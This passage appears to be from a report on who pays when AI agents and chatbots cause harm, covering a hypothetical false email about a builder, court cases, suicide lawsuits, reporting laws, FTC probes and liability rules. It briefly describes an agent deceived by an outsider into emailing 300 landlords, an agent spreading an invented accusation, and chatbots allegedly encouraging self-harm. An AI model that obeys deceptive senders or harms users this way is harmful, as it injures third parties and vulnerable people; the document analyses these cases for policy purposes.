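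Something very similar happened in *Agents of Chaos*, where an agent sent its contacts an invented accusation and several of them got in touch about it within minutes. Shapira and colleagues don't say who should answer for their agents' acts, but for a different case they list as possible candidates the person who made the request, the agent, its owner, the developers of the software around the model, and the model's provider.

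The outsider deserves most of the blame, because he lied on purpose and could have prevented all the harm by not lying. But Carl may never find him, and the outsider may have no money.

The employee who normally uses the agent is the least promising person to sue. She may not have known about the email. If she approved it without reading it, she shares the fault, but employers usually pay for harm their staff cause at work.

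The case against the operator, here the property company, is much stronger. It let the agent write to 300 people without approval, and it could have checked the sender's account ID or capped the number of recipients. The company profits from the agent, and Carl can easily find the company because its name is on the email. In its defence, the company can't inspect the model and may have believed the provider's safety claims.

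Only the provider can make the model harder to deceive, and it can do so for every customer at once. However, the provider didn't choose the agent's permissions, and no provider has a model that resists every attack. A sensible default is probably for the operator to pay Carl, then recover some of the money from the provider if the model was worse than promised.

The agent can't pay for the harm, since it owns nothing and isn't a legal person. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open which of those companies should pay.

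### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

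That helps Carl a little by making it harder for an operator to blame its software. But a small claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called this one a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline also owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, whereas Carl has no contract with the property company.

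*Walters v. OpenAI* is closer to Carl's case and less encouraging for him. A journalist received a false claim from ChatGPT that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed it and Walters had suffered no loss. Carl could argue that the landlords believed the email and that he lost $40,000.

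### The deaths of users

Lawsuits over deaths have produced settlements and allegations, but few findings. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son died by suicide as a result of intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. Character.AI asked to appeal immediately, arguing that users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025).

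In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026). ABC 17 News reported that four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas had been settled, but their terms were not immediately available. Garcia's case ended without a verdict on whether the chatbots caused her son's death.

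Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18, but the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a newer feature still let minors set up explicit and romantic stories.

On 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI were pending before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of a 15-year-old says that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy disclosed suicidal thoughts. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a separate suit, in which parents allege that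 ChatGPT planned how their daughter should come off the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not negligence. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would require them to prove negligence. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because American courts often judge a design defect by asking whether a safer design was practical. Either way, the families must show that the conversations caused the deaths, which is hard to prove for any one person because existing research can establish little about cause.

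State attorneys general have an easier task in one respect, because they can usually prove that a company misled consumers without proving what caused a particular death. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The suits also raise "rogue" agents, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These allegations are the most relevant to cloud-hosted agents and, like the rest, are unproven.

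### Duties to report and disclose

Lawsuits come after the harm, but legislators have also created duties that apply whether or not anybody sues. The strictest of these duties cover very few companies.

| Law | Main duty | Start | Who must comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
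| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Report serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2026 | Suppliers of any AI system that deals directly with people |
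| New York companion law | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to an AI | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions |
| California SB 243 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots |

The New York figures are in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

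The American incident laws would not help Carl. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which model weights are stolen or a model deceives its developer. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. A false email about a builder is far below these thresholds, and the suicide of one user after months of conversation probably doesn't count either.

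The EU has a broader reporting duty for suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Suppliers must report serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, and within 10 days after a death. The EU planned to start enforcing this duty in August 2026 but has moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules to December 2027. An agent that emails landlords is unlikely to be high-risk.

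The disclosure rule covers many more businesses, because a company that sells an agent under its own name can be its supplier under EU law even if the model comes from OpenAI. The rule addresses cases like the one in ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). A voice agent called "Daniel" phoned an Australian radio host, who took several minutes to realise it wasn't a person. But disclosure wouldn't have protected Carl, because the landlords could have known an agent wrote the email and still believed it.

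Companion laws also apply to operators of any size. New York requires a reminder that the user is not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its law exempts bots used only for customer service and some other business purposes, so it may not protect a lonely customer who confides in a shop's agent every night.

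### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use AI companions. Its 2026 investigation is about wider safety failures. Walker (2026) reported it on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public hadn't known about.

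On 15 October, Curi (2026) was the first to report, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. They included records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

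A subpoena isn't a finding that a company broke the law. The investigation could still be valuable, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence that outside researchers can only request. But it is a poor way to get compensation, and an agency that looks for deceived consumers may have little to offer someone like Carl, who never used the product.

### Where nobody has to answer

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies' agents cause a harm together. In the earlier example of the invented hotel tax, Ana could sue the travel company, which would reply that it had only passed on the hotel's price. Courts could let her collect the full amount from any company in the chain and leave the companies to divide the bill. This helps victims, but the richest company may pay for a mistake that was mostly someone else's. If 200 agents overload a booking site while each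 behaves reasonably, nobody may be liable under a rule based on fault.

An operator may also be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August, and computing was its largest reported expense, so legal claims were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy.

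Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, and listed the court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. After such a sale, people with claims generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the buyer. Disney's opening bid of $20 million is well short of the debt, though it covers only some of the assets. Unlike Character.AI, a person who runs an open-weight model on a rented server may have nothing to sell.

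Many incidents also fall under no AI reporting law. Binance had no duty under SB 53 to report the misuse of its AI tool in the October theft, because it doesn't develop frontier models. Financial and data protection rules may still have applied. The property company could delete the email about Carl and tell nobody, and no regulator would know if a hundred other companies had the same problem that month.

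### Strict liability, fault or insurance

A numerical example helps compare liability rules. Suppose the property company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $40,000 loss like Carl's, so the expected harm is $800 a year. Checking senders' account IDs costs $500 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%, which reduces the expected harm by $600. Having a person approve every mass email costs another $3,000 and could prevent at most the remaining $200.

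Under fault-based liability, a reasonable company checks IDs and skips the approvals. If an attack succeeds anyway, Carl bears the loss because the company wasn't careless. Under strict liability, the company takes the same precautions but pays Carl for his loss. It also has to count that $200 a year when it decides whether the agent is worth having.

Strict liability is fairer to Carl, who gained nothing from the agent. He also wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside software he can't inspect. The main objection is that strict liability could make agents more expensive to use than people, even where agents are safer. In the United States, a company whose human assistant fell for the same trick would usually owe Carl nothing unless someone had been careless. Constitutional protection for speech also limits strict liability for defamation there. Strict liability for providers would make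 them pay for harm caused by permissions that operators chose, and might stop developers from publishing model weights.

The EU has chosen strict liability for defective products, and its new directive treats software as a product. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation, so Carl would still need another kind of claim.

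Fault-based liability has the advantage of rewarding care, but care is hard to define when models change every few months. To prove fault, Carl would need the company's logs and an expert to read them, which could easily cost more than $40,000. One remedy is to presume fault when an operator can't produce its logs. The European Commission proposed similar help with proof for people harmed by AI in 2022, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

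Compulsory insurance would compensate people harmed by operators who can't pay, and insurers could charge less to companies that check senders' IDs. But insurance works much better for independent accidents than for faults that many operators share. If 10,000 operators each have a 0.5% chance of a $40,000 claim, an insurer expects 50 claims a year, worth $2 million, and could charge each operator $260. If a flaw in one popular model affects 30% of those operators in the same year, the claims come to $120 million, but the insurer has collected only $2.6 million in premiums. Insurers could limit their exposure to any single model, or require its provider to cover losses above some amount. Only the provider can repair the flaw, so it makes sense for the provider to bear most of that risk.
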